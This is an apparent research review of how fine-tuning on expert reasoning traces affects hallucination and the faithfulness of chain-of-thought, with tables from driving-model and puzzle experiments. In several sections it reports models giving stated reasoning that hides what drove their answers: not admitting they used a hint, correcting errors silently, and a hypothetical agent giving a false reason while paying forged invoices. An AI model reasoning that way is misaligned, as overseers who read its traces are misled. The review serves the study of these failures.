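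These results are promising, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters and were not reasoning models. To learn a new style of reasoning from a stronger teacher's long traces, the student has to change many of its predictions, and a penalty that keeps it close to its old ones might slow that down.

Dang and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy called KnownPatch, which saves some known facts for the end of training. When the final 20% of the data consisted of known facts, the model's accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data worked less well. The method also protected accuracy on attributes that the final examples didn't cover, so it does more than refresh particular facts. It requires the developer to identify the known facts first, as Gekhman and colleagues did with 170 answers per question.

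### Schulman's argument about guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different argument in a 2023 talk. Training a model on an expert's answers to every question teaches it to answer from the information it has, but also to make up plausible answers when it lacks that information. Replacing some of the answers with "I don't know" can cause the opposite problem, because the model then learns to respond that way even when it has the information. The right demonstration depends on what information the model has, which the person writing the demonstration can't see.

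RL can avoid this problem because it scores the model's own answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -1 and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. The developer doesn't need to know which questions the model is likely to get right.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that their results with invented places are evidence against a purely behavioural explanation like Schulman's. Every condition included the same number of facts unknown to the model, so a general habit of guessing should have caused similar harm in each. But they tested only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions that the model can't answer, where the harm is that it guesses confidently instead of admitting it doesn't know.

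Dang and colleagues cite an experiment by Katie Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. Forgetting and guessing are therefore best treated as separate problems. Self-distillation can preserve facts the model has already learned, but the frozen copy was trained only on questions with answers, so keeping the model close to it won't train the model to answer "I don't know."

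### When the expert has seen more than the student

A similar problem arises when the missing information is about the case at hand. Suppose a doctor reads patients' scans and writes notes on them. The scans of 30 in 100 patients show a shadow, and for these the doctor writes, "Because of the shadow, I recommend a biopsy." For everyone else, the doctor writes that the scan is clear. The training data contains the doctor's notes and the referral letters, but not the scans, and the letters give no hint of which patients have a shadow.

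The student's loss on new patients is lowest when it mentions a shadow 30% of the time. On average, it will report a shadow in 30 of 100 new patients, and only 9 of those 30 will have one. It will recommend 21 unnecessary biopsies and tell 21 patients with a shadow that their scans are clear. More data doesn't help, because the letters don't contain the answer. Writing "I haven't seen the scan" would raise the loss, because the doctor never wrote that.

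Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed what happens after the student has written such a sentence, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In the doctor's notes, the word "shadow" is perfect evidence of a shadow, because the doctor had looked. When the student writes the same word, it is evidence of nothing, and the chance that the patient has a shadow is still 30%. In the notation of causal inference,

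$$P(\text{shadow}\mid \text{doctor writes it}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{shadow}\mid do(\text{student writes it})) = 0.3$$

where "do" marks an action the student takes itself, as opposed to something it observes. Ordinary SFT doesn't teach the student this difference. It continues from its own words as it would from the doctor's, so it recommends the biopsy with full confidence. Ortega and colleagues call such mistaken inferences auto-suggestive delusions.

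One proposed fix, which resembles DAgger, is to train the student on what the expert would have done after the student's own choices. In the medical example, the student would write "because of the shadow", and a doctor with access to the scan would then give the right treatment for that patient. The doctor would choose a biopsy only 30% of the time, so the student would learn not to rely on its own sentence. The student still wouldn't know what was on the scan, so it needs either the scan itself or examples in which the expert says the scan is missing.

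Driving data can have the same gap even without the labels that use future information. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's cars recorded video from seven cameras around the vehicle, but the model in the experiments used only two forward-facing ones. The annotators' labelling tool also showed a bird's-eye view with the lane layout and boxes around obstacles. In one situation they labelled, a car needs to change lanes but has to wait because the other lane is blocked. If the blocking vehicle is alongside or behind, the annotator may see it when the model can't. The model then learns how often to mention such vehicles instead of when they are there.

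### Describing a scene without looking closely

A model can also invent or miss things when the evidence is in the image it is given. NVIDIA notes that next-token prediction doesn't enforce agreement with the image. Using the image does lower the loss whenever it helps to predict the text, but the reduction can be very small.

Suppose that when a car stops at a crossing, the expert's trace names a pedestrian 90% of the time and a cyclist 10% of the time. A model that ignores the image and predicts these proportions has an average loss of 0.33 on that word, while a model that recognises the road user has a loss of almost zero. If the split is 99% to 1%, the model that ignores the image has an average loss of only 0.06. Training therefore rewards the model least for recognising rare things, even though a habitual description is most likely to be wrong when they appear.

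The construction site in *Alpamayo-R1* fits this explanation. The SFT model's trace leaves out the barriers and describes the situation as straightforward. According to the trace, the car isn't reacting to any particular road user or obstacle, which contradicts its statement that the car is following a red car. Nearly every phrase in the trace would suit thousands of ordinary drives. After RL, the model's trace for the same scene mentions the traffic cones and has the car move right to avoid the barriers.

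In NVIDIA's second scene, pedestrians have almost finished crossing. The SFT model describes a car waiting under the traffic rules but omits that it will soon be able to go. In the trace after RL, the car accelerates once the pedestrians have cleared the path.

In both scenes the model misses something important, and two scenes are too few to show how often it invents an object. They also come from a version with only 0.5 billion parameters, so weak visual perception may explain the errors as much as the training loss does. NVIDIA's broader measure, a grade from 0 to 5, rose from 3.1 to 4.5 with a reward for reasoning quality. But the grade covers both the driving decision and its causes, and a trace can lose marks for omitting a real cyclist as well as for inventing one.

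To measure invention directly, researchers would need a list of everything visible in each test scene. They could then test a model on the same images before and after SFT and count the objects it names that aren't there. A second model, trained on the same traces shuffled between scenes, would show how much of the text comes from learned text patterns alone.

### What long reasoning adds

Long reasoning could make a model more accurate about facts by giving it time to recall related information and reject bad guesses. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

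| Training for reasoning | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-9B | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +0.1 | −5.7 |
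| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| SFT only | Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | −3.3 | −16.0 |
| SFT only | Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | −5.0 | +1.1 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B | −2.6 | +1.7 |

All five models trained only with SFT did worse on average across the two tests, but the largest drops came from RL without SFT. RL can therefore also make a model less reliable about facts.

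The apparent benefit of combining the two methods is less certain, because Yao and colleagues compared released models instead of training their own. Their baseline for Qwen3-32B was the same model with its reasoning switched off, so that comparison measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not of training. The baselines for DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller GLM model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Only the larger GLM model had a pretrained baseline, like most of the models in the other two groups.

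Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because saying "I don't know," inventing an answer, and never reaching one all score zero. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to look for traces that got stuck, repeatedly returning to the same faulty idea. It found them in 10–18% of the wrong answers from a distilled Qwen model, compared with about 6% for the larger GLM model.

Confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy in two of the distilled models. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.11 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.11 to 0.13 for the distilled Qwen2.5-14B. For the larger GLM model, it fell from 0.15 to 0.12. A wider gap makes it harder to catch invented facts by checking whether a model repeats its answer.

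### Why checking a fact can make it worse

A model can check arithmetic by working out the result another way, but when it checks a remembered fact, it often has only the same memory to consult. If it has learned from experts to write "let me double-check" but has no separate way to check, it may repeat an error with more confidence.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed false claims through long traces about internet standards, a subject where official documents settle what is true. They compared traces that led to correct answers with traces in which the model got a sound question wrong:

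| Average per trace | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 |
| Explicit reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 |

The hallucinated traces contained about twice as much reflection, but this doesn't prove that reflection caused the errors. A model is likely to reflect more on questions that are difficult for it, and it will also get more of those wrong. Some of the reflection helped, since the model corrected about 42% of its false claims in these traces and rejected another 13%.

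Lu and colleagues also planted false statements in 863 questions. The model consistently rejected the error in 92 of them and consistently gave a hallucinated answer in 484. On average, it adopted only about a quarter of the planted statements, but each trace also contained about five false claims of the model's own. In some traces, the model identified the planted error and then invented facts that made the question's premise seem reasonable.

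Lu and colleagues' editing experiment is better evidence that errors persist once a trace is under way. They inserted corrections into hallucinated traces and let the model continue. The model accepted 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the edits led to a correct final answer. In many of the other cases, it returned to its earlier claim or introduced a new error. They didn't compare models with different training, so this could be a weakness of long reasoning in general rather than of SFT specifically.

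### False facts and false explanations

A statement such as "I braked because a pedestrian was crossing" makes a claim about the road and a claim about the decision. Either can be false without the other:

| | The mention of a pedestrian affected the braking | Something else determined the braking |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian was crossing | True fact, true explanation | True fact, false explanation |
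| Nobody was crossing | False fact, but it did influence the action | False fact, false explanation |

Checking the image can reveal that a model invented a pedestrian, but it can't show whether a real pedestrian influenced the braking. A model could pass every test of visual accuracy and still give the wrong reason for its actions. For example, it could always name the most noticeable road user, even when its path depended on the car ahead.

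The imagined medical student is in the opposite position. It recommends the biopsy because of its own statement about the shadow, which has no basis. Making its decisions depend more closely on its reasoning would make this worse, because it would rely more on the invented shadow when it should ignore it.

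## Why the stated reasoning and the action come apart

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a medical exam question about a man with a painful, blurry right eye. The question referred to a photograph of the eye, but the model received only the text. In its trace, the model invented an ulcer typical of herpes simplex keratitis and concluded that the symptoms fitted that disease. It then contradicted the trace by choosing a different option, herpes zoster keratitis, as its final answer.

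An action can also agree with the trace without depending on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4 and answered 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that the written steps had little influence on the answer, which came from the hint.

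Sometimes the model works out the right choice and then doesn't make it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B calculate which of several buttons to press for the best long-run reward. It usually calculated correctly, but even then it often pressed a different button. Because the reasoning is correct in these cases, someone who graded only the trace would find nothing wrong.

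### The cost of ignoring the trace

The SFT loss for one example splits into a part for the trace and a part for the action, as Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) write in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*:

$$-\log p(r,a\mid x) = -\log p(r\mid x)\;-\;\log p(a\mid r,x)$$

When the model predicts the action, it can use both the input $x$ and the expert's trace $r$. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASE* that it can therefore get from the instruction to the answer without using the reasoning. The loss penalises this only if it makes the predictions worse.

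The size of that penalty follows from the formula. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. If a model uses the trace, the best it can do is match the true probabilities $p(a\mid r,x)$, and if it ignores the trace, the best it can do is match $p(a\mid x)$. The average difference in loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(a\mid r,x)}{p(a\mid x)}\right] = I(A;R\mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between action and trace, given the input. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the action for someone who already knows the input. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses conditional mutual information to measure how much a model's later steps and answers depend on its earlier steps.

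Assume that a car must either brake or continue, that the camera images settle which with 95% certainty, and that the expert's trace settles the rest. The penalty for ignoring the trace is then

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Assume also that the trace has 40 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats each, or 20 nats in total. Ignoring the trace then adds only about 1% of the trace loss. For a maths trace of 5,000 tokens at 0.3 nats each, the same penalty would be about 0.013% of the trace loss.

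Averaging the loss over tokens also gives a short answer less weight when the trace is long. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests this may be one reason why models trained on traces and moves solved fewer game puzzles on the first attempt than models trained on moves alone, although they did better when allowed 16 attempts. A fault in how the trained models handled positions in longer texts may also have contributed. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the imbalance is reversed because the path has 128 tokens and the trace only about 40.

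A model may still learn to use its trace when the penalty for ignoring it is small. Much of the trace loss comes from unpredictable wording that training can't remove, so 0.2 nats may be a larger share of the loss that training can still reduce than of the total. Ignoring the trace adds only 0.05 nats in 19 scenes out of 20, but it adds 3.0 nats in the remaining one, where training strongly corrects the action. Copying the decision is also easy to learn if the trace ends with "so I will brake".

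When the input fully determines the action, a model that ignores the reasoning trace has the same loss as one that reads it. The two models behave differently only when the trace and the input disagree, such as when the image shows a red light and the trace describes a green one. Careful expert data contains few such examples, so SFT barely tests whether the model follows the trace or the input.

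### When the model needs to write the steps

Taken literally, the formula gives zero mutual information for a well-posed maths problem, however useful the trace is, because the problem determines the answer. But a model usually can't get from a hard problem to its answer in one step, so the relevant comparison is with the best guess it can make without the trace, which may be poor.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested models on a task of this kind. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the model applies a list of swaps, writing out the contents of every box after each swap. When the list had four or more swaps and the models had to answer directly, every capable model up to 14 billion parameters scored close to the 4.2% expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. The penalty for ignoring the trace in such a task would be about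 $\ln 24 = 3.2$ nats, or 16 times the penalty in the braking example.

Xin then replaced one correct arrangement in the written steps with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model applied the remaining swaps to the false arrangement and gave the resulting answer, it had followed the edit. The table covers only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point:

| Qwen3 model | Followed the edit, pretrained only | Followed the edit, after post-training |
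|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39% | 44% |
| 1.7B | 58% | 86% |
| 4B | 93% | 91% |
| 8B | 93% | 94% |
| 14B | 97% | 100% |

In models with 4 billion or more parameters, post-training made almost no difference. The gap at 1.7 billion probably reflects a difference in ability, because the post-trained version got its steps right much more often (93% of the time, compared with 53%). Post-training includes more than SFT, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, but it does show that these models didn't learn to ignore steps they needed during full post-training.

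Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger models often depend less on their reasoning traces. Xin's result is compatible with that if larger models can solve more of the ordinary test questions without a trace. The same model may depend heavily on its trace for a long calculation but hardly at all for a question it can answer immediately.

### The danger of trusting a trace

Relying on the trace is useful only if the trace is reliable. If the labeller in the braking example wrote the reasons after seeing what happened next, the trace predicts the action perfectly in training, and the model can learn to rely on it. On the road, the model writes the trace from the images alone, so the trace adds no information about what happens next.

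Under the same assumptions, 5% of scenes require braking and the model writes a reason to brake in 5% of scenes, but those scenes are no more likely than others to require it. If the model always follows its own trace, it brakes needlessly in 4.75% of all scenes and fails to brake when it should in another 4.75%, so it is wrong 9.5% of the time. A model that ignored the trace and always chose the more likely action would be wrong 5% of the time. These error rates are also derived from assumed figures, but the underlying mistake is what Ortega and colleagues call an auto-suggestive delusion.

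*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes how training contributes to this problem. A human-written solution leads to a correct answer, so each step narrows down what that answer can be. A model that learns this pattern may treat its own early steps as equally informative, even when they are guesses.

In Xin's experiment, this trust persisted even though the prompt still contained the starting arrangement and every swap, which was all the models needed to detect the planted error. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases.

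The derivation doesn't apply to a trace that makes information already in the input easier for the model to use. Such a trace can make a decision more accurate, for example by counting the cars in an image or comparing two distances.

### What fine-tuning does to dependence

Lobo and colleagues carried out an early study of whether fine-tuning weakens the link between trace and answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, common-sense questions or GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. They then had each model reason step by step and applied three tests adapted from Lanham and colleagues:

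- Early stopping: they cut the trace off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked for an answer. If the answer is the same as with the full trace, the missing steps probably weren't needed.
- Filler: they replaced the later steps with "(...)". An unchanged answer again suggests that the content of those steps didn't matter.
- Paraphrase: they reworded the later steps without changing the meaning. Here an unchanged answer is a good sign, because it suggests that the answer didn't depend on particular words.

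A model that ignores its trace altogether would pass the paraphrase test perfectly, so the result means little without the other two.

Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's answers on most datasets already changed little when its traces were cut short. The smaller Llama model became less dependent on its reasoning after training on the common-sense questions or on MedQA, one of the two medical sets. Its answers stayed the same more often when the reasoning was cut short or replaced with filler, and on average they stayed the same less often when the reasoning was paraphrased. Lobo and colleagues trained small add-on layers in place of the full model, and the model became less dependent on its reasoning for medical and common-sense questions with three different sizes of these layers.

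This is weak evidence about imitating expert reasoning, because only the GSM8K training data included such reasoning. The other datasets gave the models only answers. The Llama models trained on GSM8K were also more likely to produce faithful traces than those trained on MedQA or the common-sense questions. Some of the decline may reflect worse writing. On the eye question, the fine-tuned Llama model restated the symptoms step after step, adding each time that the condition needed immediate attention. Cutting such a trace in half removes almost nothing that could affect the answer.

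Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested SFT on expert traces more directly and got the opposite result. They chose eight puzzle tasks, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku, where after RL Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning had almost no effect on its answers. They then collected worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, fine-tuned Qwen on different numbers of them, and repeated the RL.

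They used two measures. For causal importance, they cut the trace at every token and averaged how far the probability of the final answer was from its value with the full trace. A score of zero means that the answer was settled before the reasoning began. For sufficiency, they checked whether another model, GPT-4o mini, gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it also had the question. These are the approximate scores at the end of RL:

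| Expert traces used for SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without SFT to roughly 0.5–0.63 with the larger sets of traces. As few as 64 demonstrations gave the model a way of reasoning that it kept using.

However, the SFT stage trained the model only on the traces, not the answers. Of the two loss terms, it kept $-\log p(r\mid x)$ and dropped $-\log p(a\mid r,x)$, so the model could not learn a shortcut from question to answer during SFT. The scores were also measured after RL. The experiment therefore shows that copying expert reasoning can make answers depend more on the reasoning, but ordinary SFT on both traces and answers might not increase that dependence as much.

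The choice of training traces matters too. *LIFT* (2025) describes fine-tuning three models on traces selected because replacing a step with an irrelevant fact changed the answer. On all three reasoning tests, the models' answers then depended more on their written steps, and accuracy held up.

### Mismatches that appear during training

Pengmei and colleagues used the full loss, which covers both traces and answers, so their experiment comes closest to pure imitation. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial database. In one task, the model received several people's names and an attribute such as height, listed each person's value as its trace, and then named the person with the highest or lowest. The test questions were about people who appeared in none of the worked examples, though the model had learned the individual facts about them.

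Early in training, the models got both the traces and the answers wrong. Later they gave many correct answers with faulty traces, and the two matched only after much longer training. The mismatch was larger and lasted longer on harder versions of the tasks. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the procedure. This fits the derivation, since the loss rewards a correct answer whether or not it comes from the trace.

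However, they measured whether the trace and the answer were correct, not whether changing the trace would change the answer. A model that learns to get both right may still produce them separately. They also trained only small models without general pretraining, so a large pretrained model may not go through the same phases.

In another task, models trained on complete expert demonstrations had to find the one person who met several conditions. They first listed everyone who met each condition, then had to name the person who appeared on every list. On questions like those in training, the lists and answers were all correct. On new questions with two conditions, the models wrote the correct lists 93% of the time but gave the right answer only 1% of the time. With three conditions, the figures were 84% and 7%. The models could reproduce the expert's working on new questions, but they usually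 couldn't get from the lists to the answer.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that had not been trained on expert traces for the task. In a bandit problem, each of several buttons gives a random reward with its own unknown average, and the player has a fixed number of presses. Always pressing the best button so far risks missing a better one. The standard UCB (upper confidence bound) method scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it, then picks the button with the highest score.

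They prompted Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 presses each. In 87% of its traces, the button with the highest calculated score was the right one. Even when the trace was correct, the model chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button it had scored highest only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but the pattern is the same.

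The definitions used for the count suggest that Gemma's main difficulty was choosing an untried button, even after it had worked out that it should, rather than a general failure to act on knowledge. Once the model has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, and Schmied and colleagues count choosing it as optimal. All the choices they call greedy must therefore have been made when an untried button had the highest score. When they had the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the UCB method.

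After RL on their own reasoning, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models both lost less reward relative to the best possible play, and the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during RL raised that share from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues conclude that RL narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But the rates of correct traces and greedy choices were measured on the 27B model without RL, so the improvements in the smaller models support this conclusion only indirectly.

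Schmied and colleagues also used SFT to train models on 32,000 games played by the UCB method, with and without written reasoning, and both versions lost about as little reward as the expert. The history of presses and rewards determines the expert's next move, so the models could learn to choose it directly from that history. In this situation, the loss does the least to make a model use its written reasoning.

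### Agents that reason before each action

A software agent alternates between reasoning and acting many times. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), an agent repairing a program writes reasoning at each turn, then views a file, runs a command or edits code, and receives the result. SFT trains the agent to reproduce the reasoning and the action in each turn, given everything that came before.

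An agent's history often makes its next action easy to predict. If a test has just failed with an error in a named file, the obvious next step is to open that file, whatever reasoning the agent writes first. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) uses this predictability to shorten recorded agent runs. It identifies removable reasoning using likelihoods, then fine-tunes the agent on the shortened runs so that it learns when to act without reasoning.

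An agent's written reasoning can affect its actions even when the agent doesn't need it. An agent might open the right file when it writes no reasoning, but open the wrong one after writing a false statement about the error. Measuring this effect would mean changing the reasoning before a tool call and counting how often the call changes, in agents before and after SFT.

### The same faults without imitation

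Reasoning models trained in other ways also give explanations that leave out what drove the answer. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that put a suggested answer in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In other cases, models made an error in the written steps and corrected it without saying so. One calculated a triangle's longest side as 16, then used the correct value of 13 to calculate the perimeter. These models' training combined several methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of SFT.

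RL that rewards only the final answer can weaken the link between a model's stated reasoning and its answer. Before testing SFT, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this kind of RL on 40 tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency ended up low, a version trained to answer without reasoning scored about 5 percentage points higher on average than the reasoning version. On the other tasks, the reasoning version scored 18 points higher. The reward encourages useful reasoning when the model needs it to reach the answer, and otherwise leaves the reasoning text unconstrained.

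The evidence against SFT in particular is therefore limited. A model trained with the full loss can still answer without using its trace, and Pengmei and colleagues observed mismatches in such models. But demonstrations can also make a model's answer depend more on its trace, and the SFT loss at least includes the trace, whereas a reward for the answer alone does not.

### What people who read traces need

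Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. To test for dependence, they suggest replacing a statement in the trace with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, that statement was not a reason for it.

Consistency is much easier to achieve. In the braking example, suppose the model picks its stated decision and its action independently, with a 5% chance of braking each time. The two agree 90.5% of the time, although neither influences the other. If the model always picks the more likely option for both, they agree every time.

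An agent that approves invoices might write "The invoice matches the order, so I will pay it" before each payment, but actually pay any supplier whose name it recognises. If a reviewer checks 1,000 payments and every invoice matches its order, the stated reason will look like the real one. When a forged invoice arrives under a familiar name, the agent will write the same sentence and pay. The reviewer could not have predicted this from the 1,000 payments, because each one had both a matching invoice and a familiar supplier.

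A reviewer can change an agent's action by editing its stated reasoning only if the action depends on that reasoning. Suppose an agent writes that an invoice matches the order and then pays it. Changing the sentence to "The invoice does not match the order" should stop the payment if it depends on the stated match, but the agent will still pay if the payment depends on the supplier's name.

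## Tests of whether driving models act on their stated reasoning

NVIDIA's driving model predicted better paths after it had learned to explain them. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA fine-tuned copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the same driving clips. One copy learned only the recorded paths. Another learned to write a list of basic manoeuvres before each path, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and a third learned to write a full reasoning trace. *Alpamayo-R1* gives these errors on a set of hard scenes, where the models also received the car's route:

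| What the model writes before the path | Error over 3 seconds | Error over 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.315 m | 0.994 m |
| Basic manoeuvres | 0.301 m | 0.928 m |
| Reasoning trace | 0.290 m | 0.868 m |

The error is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. Traces reduced the six-second error by about 13 cm, and the list of manoeuvres, which contains no causes, reduced it by just over half as much. Results on ordinary scenes were less consistent. The manoeuvres provided most of the gain for a 3-billion-parameter model without a route, but slightly increased the error for the 0.5-billion-parameter model without a route.

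NVIDIA gives no error bars for these figures, and it scored each model on whichever of six sampled paths was closest to the human driver's, although a car can follow only one. In another experiment, on a broader set of scenes, the path that the SFT model rated most likely was off by 2.12 m on average. Variety alone can also improve a best-of-six score. If different traces lead to even slightly different paths, one of the six is more likely to land near the human driver's, even if the typical path hasn't improved.

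NVIDIA also let the models drive in a simulator, in 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each:

| Measure | Trained on paths only | Trained on traces and paths |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17.0 ± 3.0% | 11.0 ± 2.0% |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4.0 ± 3.0% | 3.0 ± 2.0% |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| The same score, counting only at-fault encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

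Across the 75 scenarios, close encounters fell from three to about two. If the ± figures are standard errors and the two sets of runs are independent, the gain in distance is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The at-fault score, which barely changed, excludes encounters in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car. This exclusion is reasonable because the other vehicles in the simulator replay recorded movements and can't brake for a car that slows unexpectedly. But it is unclear from NVIDIA's definition whether the score still counts driving off the road, where the model improved most.

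Even a large and certain gain wouldn't tell us whether the model acts on its text, because NVIDIA's models differ in their training as well as in what they write before each path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, also compared separately trained models, but took a much less favourable view of reasoning. They built a set of driving traces, trained their own models with SFT and RL, and varied whether the models had traces, images and "textual priors" (information supplied in the prompt). According to Manalu and colleagues, planning could stay strong without the traces, and even without the images, but got worse without the priors. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than a step towards it.

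If a model can plan well without images, many of the test paths must be predictable without looking at the road, so planning scores are a poor guide to whether a model has understood the scene. The success of a model trained without reasoning traces doesn't show what a model trained with them does with its reasoning text, because the first model may have learned another way to plan. To find that out, researchers have to change the reasoning text of a single trained model and keep everything else the same.

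### Changing the text while the scene stays the same

Manalu and colleagues ran this experiment on four driving models. AutoVLA writes structured reasoning, then generates its path as a series of action tokens with the reasoning in its context. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 write one sentence of reasoning, and a separate component produces the path from the language model's internal state. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives an internal vector, not the written answers. The researchers left out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't receive the reasoning, so editing the text could not affect the path.

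For each scene, they first let the model write its own trace and produce a path. They then replaced the trace with an edited version and generated the path again, using the same images, motion history and random seed. There were five kinds of edit:

- Rewrite: another language model changes the decision. "Nudge left" around a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" around a truck on the left.
- Negation: a fixed template denies the decision, for example by stating that the path is clear and the car needn't stop.
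- Swap: a decision sentence from a different scene replaces the original.
- Filler: meaningless tokens replace the text, with the length unchanged.
- Deletion: the text disappears.

Any change of wording might shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase each trace, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase scene by scene. For an edit $T$ in scene $s$, the paired effect is

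$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path after the model's own trace, $a_T$ the path after the edited trace and $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after the paraphrase. $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths.

Suppose a car is slowing for a pedestrian, and an edit reverses the decision to stop. With invented numbers and only three points per path, the car's distance from its starting point might be:

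| Time | Own trace | Paraphrase | Reversed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10.0 m | 10.0 m | 10.2 m |
| 4 seconds | 14.0 m | 14.3 m | 15.0 m |
| 6 seconds | 15.0 m | 15.6 m | 17.7 m |
| Average change from own trace | – | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |

The paired effect is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 m. If the paraphrase had also moved the path by 1.3 m, the effect would be zero, because the model would have reacted to new wording as much as to a new decision.

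To judge whether 1.0 m is a large shift, Manalu and colleagues blanked the same model's camera images and measured how far the path moved. If blanking the images moved the path by 5 m, for example, reversing the decision would have 20% as large an effect.

### Which edits moved the path

They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a public driving dataset, and 349 recorded events from PhysicalAI-AV, a dataset from NVIDIA, and ran each test with three random seeds. These are the average paired effects in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras in the last column:

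| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
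| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

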